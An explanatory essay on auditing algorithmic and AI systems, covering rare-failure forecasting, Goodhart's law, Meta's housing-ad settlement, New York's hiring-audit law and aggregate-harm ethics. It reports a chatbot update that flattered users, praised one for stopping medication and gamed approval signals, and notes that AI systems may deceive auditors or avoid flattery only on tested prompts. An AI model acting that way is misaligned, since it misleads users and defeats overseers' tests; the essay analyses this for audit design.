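*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) reports a harder test of the method, using 85,601 real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Schwarzer and Niekum measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For each of eleven models, they used only 44 prompts to forecast the worst case in larger sets, and repeated this 200 times. All eleven models' median forecasts were too low, by factors of 5 to 246, at the set size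 where each model's forecasts were least accurate. Larger models weren't consistently easier to predict.

Those factors come from very small tests and each model's least favourable set size, so they shouldn't be read as typical errors. In other trials, which used 5,000 prompts to forecast the worst of 50,000, the forecasts were too high on average for four of five scores.

Forecasts can be too low because the test missed a rare kind of prompt. If 1 in 1,000 prompts is especially dangerous, a test of 44 prompts has a 96% chance of including none, while prompts from 10,000 users will include about ten. When the test includes none, the line describes only ordinary prompts, and a better method of fitting it wouldn't help.

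Parulekar and Liu (2026) found in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that some other methods of estimating rare failures can wrongly put the probability at zero, while others consistently overestimate or underestimate it. Methods that tend to overestimate did best when the scoring penalised underestimates more heavily, which is probably how a safety auditor should score them.

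A more direct approach is to replay real conversations. Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, gave earlier conversations to a new OpenAI model before its release and measured how often it misbehaved. They compared the results with what happened after release. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, according to the researchers' own summary. A set of deliberately challenging prompts predicted it 54% of the time.

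Williams and colleagues also found that public chat datasets can stand in for a company's private logs, so outside auditors could use the method. But the method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. In a service that handles a billion messages a day, such behaviour could occur up to 5,000 times daily.

### Harm in one user's continuing conversation

Many tests send a chatbot a single prompt with no information about the user. In Anthropic's data, most of the conversations that risked distorting someone's view of reality became riskier as the user built on each confirmation. The researchers rated every conversation separately, so they couldn't follow a belief that grew over several weeks of chats.

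In August 2026, Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, argued that this is a general weakness of audits:

1. A personalised chatbot adapts its replies to what it has stored or inferred about each user.
2. Auditors usually test it without that history, so they may never see the replies a particular user gets.
3. Whether a reply does harm also depends on how the user takes it. Two members of the same group may take it differently, and one person's view may change. Someone might welcome food suggestions based on their culture and later come to find them reductive.
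4. Auditors therefore can't fully define such harms in advance or by group, and should let users flag them as they occur.

One answer is to have a chatbot learn what each user finds harmful. Cha replies that the people its default assumptions fit least would have to correct it most often and reveal the most about themselves.

The main objection is that an auditor couldn't do much with the flags. If users decide what counts as harm and may change their minds, an auditor can't tell from 500 flags for one chatbot and 300 for another which is worse. The first may have users who complain more readily. Pooling the flags might reveal a pattern, but checking any one flag would require the private history of the user who raised it. Cha concedes that disagreement and change over time "resist clean measurement" and that people could misuse a reporting system.

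This objection is strong against the third step but weaker against the second. With a user's permission, an auditor could replay a conversation several times with the stored history and several times without it, since replies vary, and see how personalisation changed the next reply. She couldn't see how the rest of the conversation would have gone, because the user would have responded differently to a different reply. Angell and colleagues suggest using a simulated user for longer exchanges, but the simulated user is another proxy.

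Cha's proposal is also limited to harms that people recognise and can report. Most of the Claude users who had adopted a distorted belief still held it when the conversation ended, so they had no reason to report it. A relative or a doctor might notice the change first, but neither would normally have access to the conversation.

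## What happens when the metric becomes a target

If an auditor ranked chatbots by how often users flagged a harmful reply, a developer could improve its rank by making replies less harmful or by moving the flag button into a submenu. Other audit metrics have the same weakness. Companies learn which metric an auditor uses, and regulators sometimes write one into a law or a settlement. People then work to improve that number, and it may stop tracking the harm it was meant to measure.

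### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that any statistical regularity will tend to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." For example, a central bank might notice that one measure of the money supply moves with inflation and start to control that measure. Banks and borrowers then change how they handle money, and the measure no longer moves with inflation.

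Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the regularity needn't have been a coincidence. It can be real but depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. This matters for audits because researchers usually validate a metric before anything depends on it. An impact ratio that tracks discrimination well among employers who have never heard of it may do so much less well among employers who could lose a lawsuit over it.

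The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came later. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* credits it to Marilyn Strathern, who studied how universities responded to numerical indicators of quality. Her wording is stronger than Goodhart's, which describes only a tendency. The social scientist Donald Campbell seems to have made a related point before Goodhart. According to *Building less-flawed metrics*, Campbell was concerned with people exploiting metrics, while Goodhart was concerned with a statistical relationship that broke down when the rules changed. A metric can therefore fail in the way Goodhart described even if nobody is exploiting it.

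### Four ways for a metric to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. Write G for the goal and M for the metric.

In the *regressional* variant, choosing whatever scores best also selects for luck. Suppose M is G plus a random error, and both follow a normal distribution. Then

expected G = average + [variance of G ÷ (variance of G + variance of the error)] × (M − average).

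A hypothetical vendor trains 20 versions of its screening software. Their true impact ratios average 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and testing each version on a small sample adds random error with the same standard deviation. The best of the 20 will typically measure about 0.83, so the vendor sells that one. But only half of its lead over the average is real, so its true ratio is about 0.77, below the four-fifths threshold of 0.80. This happens even though nobody cheated and the test was unbiased for any single version. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact metric can avoid this effect. An auditor can measure it by testing the chosen version again on new applicants.

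The *extremal* variant arises when people push a metric outside the range in which anyone checked it. Among benefits offices that receive between 5 and 50 complaints a year, fewer complaints probably mean better service. But an office that receives none may have a broken complaints form, and a regulator who gave a prize for the fewest complaints would quite likely give it to that office.

Choosing a higher score can stop helping, or it can do damage. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) examines when each happens if the metric equals the goal plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, the damage is slight. But if huge errors are much more common than a normal distribution allows, and more common than equally huge successes, the metric and the goal can be negatively correlated among the top scores, so the cases with the highest scores tend to be worse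 than those just below them. A broken complaints form produces this kind of error, so an auditor should be more suspicious of an extremely good figure than of a moderately good one.

The *causal* variant occurs when someone changes the metric in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Suppose an auditor grades the letters a lender sends to rejected applicants, and finds that longer letters are usually more informative. The lender hears of this and adds two pages of standard text to every letter. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar hypothetical example from AI training, in which a model that learns to imitate human ratings treats length as a sign of quality. A chatbot trained to raise that model's ratings would then write longer answers that are no better.

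In the *adversarial* variant, the person who sets the metric and someone else have different aims. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the story, possibly invented, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding cobras. In hiring, a company might pay managers a bonus for a good impact ratio at the interview stage. Some managers then invite women they don't intend to hire. The ratio improves, and each of those women loses a day's pay to attend an interview she can't pass. A company or an AI system may also deceive its auditors, and a better metric won't prevent that on its own.

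### Effort that moves to the measured task

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that a metric can do damage even if it stays accurate. In a simple version of their model, a worker divides her effort between two tasks. She spends t1 on the first and t2 on the second, and her employer pays a1 and a2 for each unit. The effort costs her C, which depends only on the total. She therefore maximises

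a1 × t1 + a2 × t2 − C(t1 + t2).

If an extra hour of either task is equally tiring, an employee will spend it on the one that pays more. She will do both only if the pay rates for the two tasks, a1 and a2, are equal. If the employer can't measure the second task, a2 is zero, and any reward for the first will lead her to put all her effort into the first.

Suppose the engineers behind the nursing software spend 50 hours a month narrowing the gap between men and women and 50 finding applications that the program misreads. The vendor then offers a bonus for a better impact ratio, so the engineers spend all 100 hours on the gap. The gap narrows, and a second test on new applicants would confirm the improvement. But more nurses with scanned licences lose interviews, because no one is looking for misread applications.

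Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do best to pay a flat wage, with no bonus, when the task she can't measure is important enough. Another option is to give the two tasks to different people. But without the bonus the gap may stay wide, and a separate team for misread files needs its own budget and someone to judge its work. The conflict between the tasks is also weaker in practice than in the model, since many engineers care about doing their job properly and some repairs help with both tasks.

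### The settlement over Facebook's housing ads

In June 2022, the US Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, alleging that the company's algorithms discriminated when they chose who would see housing ads. A court approved a settlement six days later. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, then the highest the Act allowed. It also agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

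Meta holds an auction each time it has a chance to show someone an ad. The ad with the highest total value wins, where

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated chance that the user responds + quality score.

Those estimates can steer an ad towards one group even if the advertiser wants to reach everyone. As Meta (2023) explains, the VRS measures an ad's audience at intervals and adjusts the ad's value in later auctions to bring that audience closer to the intended one. The system receives totals with added noise, not any individual's race or gender. Meta estimates race with BISG, so the race totals include BISG's errors.

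The settlement judges each ad by two shares. A group's *eligible share* is its share of all the ad impressions, from any advertiser, that Meta showed in the past 30 days to users who fit the ad's targeting. Its *delivered share* is its share of this ad's impressions. The metric is

variance = ½ × (sum over groups of |eligible share − delivered share|).

If the eligible shares are 50% men and 50% women and the delivered shares are 40% and 60%, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%. Meta would have to move 10% of all impressions from women to men to match the target. This "variance" is different from the one used in statistics.

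The baseline also counts impressions. If an ad's target audience has 100 men who each saw 10 ads last month and 100 women who each saw 30, the women's eligible share is 75%. An ad that Meta shows three times as often to women as to men would then have a variance of zero.

In January 2023, the parties agreed on how many ads must meet the limits. These targets apply to each four-month period:

| Ads covered | Within 10% for gender | Within 5% for gender | Within 10% for estimated race | Within 5% for estimated race |
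|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 impressions | 90.2% | 78.3% | 80.1% | 56.8% |
| At least 1,000 impressions | 91.7% | 84.5% | 81.0% | 61.0% |

The U.S. Department of Justice said in *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* that court oversight would run until 27 June 2026. The consulting firm Guidehouse, which Meta proposed and pays with the department's consent, checks the results.

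### Three gaps in the terms

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) identifies three ways Meta could meet these targets without giving more people access to housing.

The metric counts impressions but does not measure *reach*, the number of different people who see an ad. If Meta shows an ad for a flat once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman, each gender gets half the impressions. If men and women also each make up half the eligible audience, the variance is zero and the ad counts as balanced, even though it reached 100 men and only one woman.

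The targets also count every ad equally, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million, and Meta may choose which ads miss the limit. Imana and colleagues estimated how much this could matter using public data on almost 33,000 political ads from 2024, which together received 1.3 billion impressions. The 81% target for race exempts 19% of ads. A random 19% would account for about 19% of impressions, but the largest 19% accounted for 78.9%. At the stricter 5% limit, Meta could exempt the largest 39% of ads, which had 90.3% of impressions.

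That calculation shows what the terms permit, but nobody has shown that Meta took advantage of them. Housing ads may also vary less in size than political ones. Meta might even find large ads easier to fix. It said in its 2023 account that each impression gives the system another chance to find a strategy that works. The agreed targets are slightly higher for ads with at least 1,000 impressions, which fits this possibility.

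The last gap is *levelling down*, which means removing a difference between groups by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. Suppose 600 men and 400 women each see an ad for a flat once, and men and women make up equal shares of the eligible audience. The variance is 10%. If Meta stops showing the ad to 200 of the men, the variance falls to zero, but those men lose a chance to hear about the flat and no woman gains one. The settlement does not prohibit a fall in the total number of impressions.

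Guidehouse's checks wouldn't reveal any of this. It recalculated the metric from totals that Meta supplied and reported a zero per cent difference from Meta's coverage figures. Without individual records, it supplemented its checks with synthetic data. Neither the totals nor the synthetic data included costs. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) correctly reported that the reviewer had verified compliance, but compliance here means that the required share of ads had a low enough variance.

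### Thirty-six pairs of ads

Imana and colleagues then tested the system from outside, as ordinary advertisers. They ran each ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which switches the VRS on, and once without the label. Meta's rules forbid running real housing ads unlabelled, so they used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They tested each of the six ads for race and for gender on three audiences, making 36 pairs.

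Each audience came from a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Because Meta doesn't report the race of the people who see an ad, the researchers took Black voters from some media markets and white voters from others, and inferred race from where Meta delivered the ad. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions.

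The system did what the settlement required. The variance for race was above 10% in all 18 tests without the system, but with it the variance fell below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15 of them. Gender variance needed less correction because it was already below 5% for 15 of the 18 unlabelled ads.

But the ads reached fewer people. With the system on, mean reach fell by 9.8% and the cost per person reached rose by 12.0%. The advertiser therefore paid for the improvement in the metric, and some people missed an ad they would otherwise have seen. Levelling down also occurred in practice. In four of the six tests with the hair product, both groups saw less of the ad. In a fifth, one group lost a good deal and the other had no matching gain. (The researchers later corrected an error in the figures for men and said that it didn't affect their conclusions.)

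Meta had also extended the system to job and credit ads, where the settlement sets no targets. When the researchers labelled the hair ad as housing, 43% to 44% of its audience was Black. With a job or credit label, the share was 55% to 60%, much closer to the 60% to 65% for the unlabelled ad. The evidence covers one ad and three audiences, but it suggests that the binding target, despite its faults, changed who saw the ad more than the voluntary promise did.

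### Splitting the budget

A low variance doesn't have to cost this much. Imana and colleagues divided each $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, for white men, white women, Black men and Black women, and compared their combined results with those of a single $20 campaign that used the VRS. Over another 36 comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in every group in the vast majority of cases, at a lower cost per person.

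They don't offer this as a finished solution. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal audiences, because some groups cost more to reach. The settlement rightly bars housing advertisers from targeting by race, so Meta would have to split the budget for them using its own estimates. Like any subgroup breakdown, the method also becomes impractical with many characteristics. Ten yes-or-no characteristics would divide $20 into 1,024 campaigns of about two cents each. The experiment does establish that the higher cost comes from Meta's design and not from the goal itself.

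The study has several limits. The two copies of each ad went to different people so that they wouldn't compete with each other, so rival advertisers may have affected one copy more than the other. Six low-budget ads in one state can't represent the whole American housing market. The researchers also couldn't see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them by averaging the results of the ads that had the system on, and ads will naturally look close to their own average. However, an independent check supports the estimate: among the accounts that Meta matched to the uploaded lists, about 43% belonged to Black users and 45% to men, compared with estimates of 42% and 45%.

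Meta offered part of a defence in its 2023 account, published two years before this evaluation. It wrote that a system with several objectives is unlikely to achieve each of them perfectly, that its measurements arrive with a delay, and that the choice of baseline needed more discussion. Those points could excuse an ad that misses the limit, but they don't explain why the total audience should shrink. The account also doesn't cover who should bear the cost.

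### New York City's audit law

Meta had no say in whether the settlement applied to it, but employers in New York City have some discretion over whether Local Law 144 applies to them. The law, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or a promotion. They must have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios by sex and race every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 can still comply.

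The law applies only if the tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this roughly means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of a tool meets this definition, so one whose recruiters glance at each application as well as the score can decide that the law doesn't apply, even if the recruiters almost always follow the score.

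In 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues reported that student investigators had searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The researchers called the result "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell whether an employer with no report broke the law, doesn't use such a tool, or has decided that its tool falls outside the definition.

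The reports that do appear may also be unrepresentative. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation, while a published ratio of 0.5 could help a rejected applicant sue. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 30 of them get a ratio below 0.8. If those 30 don't publish, the public record will contain only the 70 passes. Even an honest report can hide adverse impact by pooling many positions, as happened with the 82 positions at pymetrics that had adverse impact against Black applicants.

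The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection mostly waits for complaints. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the department had received only two between July 2023 and June 2025. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, three quarters of the calls were misdirected. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17.

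Two complaints in two years don't show that employers obey the law, because applicants can't complain about a tool if nobody told them that an employer used it. Failing to tell them is one of the violations the department is supposed to find. The Comptroller recommended that the department look for violations itself.

### When a chatbot learned to please

A developer can make its own metric less reliable without a regulator's involvement. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of the model praising terrible business ideas and congratulating someone for giving up their medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after its release.

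OpenAI explained what went wrong in an account published on 2 May. Developers train a chatbot partly by giving it a numerical reward for good replies, and the reward combines several signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. In some cases, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations may have made the flattery worse.

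This looks mostly like the causal variant. Helpful replies tend to get approval, so approval is a reasonable sign of help as long as nobody trains on it. A model trained on approval can learn to get it without helping. The same weakness appears in Anthropic's data on Claude, described earlier, where users gave more thumbs up than average to conversations that risked distorting their view of reality.

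The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in comparisons with the old version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether a model was ready measured flattery, and it released the model based on the good results. It later called this the wrong decision. Even an accurate approval rate would have been a weak test for rare harm, because a small trial may include nobody who suffers it.

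OpenAI said that it would add tests for flattery, give more weight to testers' impressions and let volunteers try some updates before release. It would also treat behavioural problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the other figures looked good. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that flattering replies to prompts designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5% to under 6%. The drop is encouraging, but the rate on those prompts is now a target too, and a model could learn to avoid flattery in the situations they cover and keep it elsewhere.

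### Defences and what they cost

Without metrics, auditors would have little to check a company's promises against. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* argues that organisations need metrics to show progress, and that auditors need a baseline for their judgements. The practical question is how to make it harder for a company to satisfy a metric without also reducing the harm.

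The most common suggestion is to use several metrics. If the settlement had set limits on variance, reach and cost together, Meta couldn't have improved variance by making reach or cost worse. *Putting Psychology to the Test* recommends the same approach for testing models, but warns that it can't prevent every side effect. Using several metrics also produces more false alarms, just as testing many subgroups does. And a company can still neglect whatever the metrics don't cover, as Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts.

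An auditor can also make people the unit of analysis. Imana and colleagues recommend calculating variance from the number of people reached, so that the woman who saw an ad 100 times would count once. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), written for the American non-profit Upturn, likewise treats reach as far more important than impressions. However, counting people requires linking each person's impressions, which takes more sensitive data than a total does. Reach can also be misleading, because a person who glimpsed an ad once counts as much as one who had time to read it.

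A metric that counts people also needs a rule for how much each ad counts. Imana and colleagues would apply the targets separately to small and large ads, so that Meta couldn't leave out most of the large ones. Weighting every ad by its audience instead would let Meta neglect the small ones. In their sample of political ads, the smallest 61% received under 10% of all impressions, so Meta could have ignored almost all of those ads and still covered 90% of impressions.

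To prevent levelling down, a regulator can set a floor on total access. For the ad that 600 men and 400 women saw, a floor of 1,000 people would rule out cutting the men to 400 but would allow 500 of each. A stricter floor, under which no group may lose anyone, would rule out that change too, so women could gain only if the ad reached more people overall. The advertiser or Meta would have to pay for the extra reach. The auditor also needs to know how many people the ad would have reached without the intervention, so Meta would have to keep running some ads the old way, with the old bias, for comparison.

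Ebadolahi adds that a fairness goal shouldn't depend on how a platform delivered ads in the past. But the settlement's baseline comes from the previous month's impressions. If Meta had been showing women fewer ads of every kind, women's eligible share would be lower, and so would the target.

Random checks make it harder for a platform to prepare only for the cases an auditor will see. If a platform mishandles 5% of its ads, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one mishandled ad. If it mishandles 1 in 1,000, the auditor needs a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance. The auditor must also be able to recognise a mishandled ad, which may require running test ads or seeing the platform's records.

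It seems better for the auditor to publish the metric and keep only the choice of cases unpredictable. If she kept the metric secret too, a company couldn't fairly be penalised for breaking a rule it had never seen, and outsiders couldn't check whether she had applied it consistently. OpenAI's testers suggest another check that a company can't easily train for, which is to let experienced people use the system freely and take them seriously when they say something feels wrong. Their impressions are slow to collect and hard to compare between products, and a company under pressure to launch will be tempted to trust the figures instead.

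## Whether a good total can excuse harm to one person

Even when an audit metric is accurate and nobody has gamed it, people can disagree about what it justifies. A company may admit that its system injured someone and still defend the system by its total:

1. What matters in judging a deployment is the harm it causes overall.
2. This deployment causes less harm overall than the alternative.
3. So the deployment is acceptable.

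Driverless cars are a good test of this argument because they now have a long record, the harm is physical, and human drivers are an obvious alternative.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, compares its cars with average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. It reports that over 270 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026, its cars had 841 fewer crashes that injured someone, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 185 such crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. Waymo also reports 55 fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, a reduction of 95%, which implies about 3 instead of 58.

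These are the company's own figures, but the evidence from an independent study also favors Waymo. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, by IIHS, an institute funded by American insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles and counts only crashes that the police would normally record. Waymo had 68% fewer of these per mile than human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), although its rate in Austin was higher. The Austin result may have been chance, since the study found only 64 such driverless crashes across all four cities.

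The second premise is about total harm, but these are rates per mile. If cheap robotaxis led people to travel more, total injuries could rise even as each mile became safer. With an 82% reduction, the distance travelled would have to grow more than fivefold to cancel the gain, so extra travel seems unlikely to reverse the result. It matters more what robotaxis replace, because some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus, which may be safer than an average driver.

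The total also doesn't show who was hurt. As with the fraction negatively affected, the figures alone can't rule out that a human driver would have avoided all 185 crashes.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. If Waymo learned that a simple software update would prevent 50 of those crashes, it couldn't justify withholding the update by pointing to the 841 it had already prevented. A system that is better than the one it replaced can still be unacceptable if a better version is readily available.

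### Adding up harm to different people

Under the first premise, harm to many people counts as if one person suffered it all. John Rawls objected to this in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he criticized utilitarianism, which in its classic form requires whatever produces the greatest total welfare. An hour at the dentist is worth it to avoid a month of toothache because the same person gets both the pain and the relief. Utilitarians apply this reasoning to a whole society, where one person may get the pain and another the relief. Rawls concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons."

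The objection, known as the *separateness of persons*, doesn't settle what to do when every option injures someone, because it also applies to the people whom human drivers would have injured.

T. M. Scanlon proposed a more definite test in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Roughly, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. Each objection must come from one person's point of view, and nobody may add several people's objections together. In his example, equipment has fallen on Jones, who works in a television station's transmitter room, and is giving him painful electric shocks. To free him, the station would have to interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon argues that the station should interrupt the match however many people are watching, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable to what Jones is suffering.

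The same reasoning applies to software that sorts patients' messages. Suppose it saves each of a million patients ten minutes but ranks one urgent message too low, and the patient who sent it dies. The time saved adds up to 19 years, but no patient gains more than ten minutes, so on Scanlon's test the total does not excuse the death.

Waymo's case is different because there are serious injuries on both sides. When the individual losses are equally bad, Scanlon allows the number of people to break the tie. His view therefore doesn't rule out a defence based on fewer injuries, but it limits what can go into the total. For example, cheaper fares and shorter journeys couldn't make up for someone's death.

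### Risks that everyone could accept in advance

Scanlon's test would rule out many ordinary activities if it were applied after we knew who had been harmed. Flying saves most passengers a few hours, but crashes occasionally kill some of them, and the victims' objections are far stronger than anyone's interest in a quick journey. Some philosophers therefore judge a policy by each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be hurt.

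Johann Frick defends this approach in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). He imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they get one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of full health and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. About 1,000 children would die with the second vaccine, but every parent, thinking only of their own child, could still reasonably choose it.

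Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) said that regulators should license automated driving only if it promises less overall harm than human driving, or "a positive balance of risks". It also said that protecting individuals takes precedence over utilitarian considerations, and it prohibited offsetting one victim against another. The commission reconciled these positions by considering the risk to each person before any accident happens. It held that programming cars to minimise injuries can be justified if this reduces the risk to every road user equally, because the programming was then in the interests even of the people who are later hurt.

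This is a better defence than a good total, but the company has to show that the risk fell for each person and not just on average.

### When the risk moves to pedestrians

Suppose a city has 500,000 people who travel by car and 500,000 who walk, and it can replace its human drivers with either of two driverless fleets.

| Deaths per year | Human drivers | First fleet | Second fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
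| Car passengers | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| Pedestrians | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 50 |

Both fleets halve the total number of deaths. The first halves everyone's risk, but the second raises a pedestrian's annual risk of death from 4 in 100,000 to 6 in 100,000. Pedestrians have a good reason to object to the second fleet, because they would be taking on extra risk to make other people's journeys safer.

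If everyone rode and walked equally often, the second fleet would halve each person's combined risk and this objection would not apply. In a real city, it would still apply to people who walk a lot and rarely ride, such as those who can't afford the fare.

*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), a report for the European Commission, recommends a rule that would exclude the second fleet: automated vehicles should not increase harm overall, and no category of road user should face more risk than with conventional driving.

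Waymo appears to meet this stricter standard. In an earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, Waymo found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 82% fewer for both cyclists and motorcyclists. But the figure for pedestrians is also an average. Suppose that 5,000 of the city's pedestrians use wheelchairs, and the first fleet's cameras often fail to recognise them. If their risk rose fivefold, from 4 to 20 in 100,000, about one of them would die each year. That death would be one of the ten in the table, so pedestrian deaths would still have halved.

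The defence also depends on what people know. If a blood test could identify the 1,000 children whom Frick's second vaccine would fail, their parents would reject the vaccine, even though the number of deaths would be the same. A hospital might tell all applicants that its software makes fewer mistakes than its clerks. But once an auditor discovers that the software misreads scanned licences, the hospital can't defend the software that way to nurses who upload scans, because it knows their risk went up.

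A company could try to keep this defence by never checking who is at risk. To prevent that, the defence should cover only risks that a reasonable investigation could not have traced to particular people. Even then, someone who had good reason to accept a risk may deserve compensation if they are harmed.

### A fair final result and an unfair test

The US Supreme Court considered a version of the argument that a good total can excuse harm to one person in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Winnie Teal and three colleagues, all Black, had been provisional supervisors in a state welfare agency for almost two years. They had to pass a written test to keep the job, and they failed. They sued under Title VII, the employment section of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. About a month before the trial, the state made its promotions, using what a lower court described as an affirmative-action programme.

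| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 | |
| Passed | 26 (54.2%) | 206 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted | 11 (22.9%) | 35 (13.5%) | 1.70 |

The test failed the four-fifths rule, but the final result favoured Black candidates. Connecticut argued that the final result was a complete defence. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. Justice Brennan wrote for the majority that the law mainly protects the individual employee, rather than the minority group as a whole. The 22 Black candidates who failed the test could not be promoted, and promoting 11 others did not help them. The state could still win by showing that the test measured skills the job required.

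The "bottom line" provision in the federal guidelines didn't help the state either, because the agencies had said that a rejected individual could still sue.

Justice Powell raised a serious objection in his dissent, which three other justices joined. The four employees had inferred from the pass rates of two groups that the test was unfair to them, without showing it directly. Powell thought that people who use group figures to prove discrimination can't stop the employer from answering with its own.

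Powell also noticed a way around the ruling. An employer could drop the pass mark and count the test score as one factor in a single decision. It could then promote Black candidates only in proportion to their numbers, without having to defend the test. In Connecticut, about 7 of the 46 people promoted would then have been Black, instead of 11. Software that combines many factors into one score raises the same difficulty, because it has no separate stage for an auditor to examine.

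The majority was right that the final result didn't undo the harm to those who failed. But Powell was right about the method of proof, and that method makes the protection for individuals narrower than the majority's language suggests. If the test had failed the same share of each race, a capable candidate who failed it would have had no claim of this kind, even if the test was a poor measure of ability to do the job.

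### A true average and an unfair charge

In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the department relied on an accurate average: women live longer than men and so draw pensions for longer. It had about 2,000 female employees and 10,000 male ones, and it required the women to pay 14.84% more into the pension fund. As a result, a woman took home less than a man on the same salary.

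Nobody disputed that women live longer on average. But many women die sooner than the average man, and those women would have paid more throughout their careers without drawing a pension for longer. The Court held that Title VII requires employers to treat employees as individuals, so even a true generalisation about women didn't justify charging each of them more.

The department replied that equal contributions would make men subsidise women. The Court answered that in any insurance scheme, people with lower risks subsidise people with higher ones, as the healthy do the sick. Chief Justice Burger, who dissented on this point, argued that sex was the only objective feature an employer could reliably use to predict the difference in cost. That is a serious practical objection, since no employer knows how long a particular woman will live. However, the department could use the average life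 expectancy of all its employees to set one rate for everyone, as the ruling in effect required.

The total did affect the remedy. Although the women won on the principle, the Court refused to order refunds of past contributions, partly because a large unexpected bill could damage pension funds and hurt innocent people.

The ruling covers only averages based on sex and the other characteristics listed in Title VII, so it wouldn't stop an insurer from charging a careful driver more because the neighbours have many accidents.

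### Disparate-impact law in late 2026

The Los Angeles rule openly treated women differently, so *Manhart* doesn't depend on the disparate-impact doctrine. *Teal* does, and the federal government has been abandoning that doctrine since 23 April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. The Leadership Conference's *Trump’s Executive Order*, a civil rights coalition's critique, quotes its aim of eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". Federal agencies have since taken these steps:

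- In September 2025, the EEOC told its investigators to close all pending disparate-impact charges, according to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2025).
- In December 2025, the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its rules under Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) examines a similar rule from the health department.
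- In January 2026, the housing department proposed to remove all its regulations on disparate impact, as the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* explains.
- In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stopped using disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reported that the rule would take effect after 90 days.
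- In August 2026, the Federal Trade Commission gave up such cases too, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

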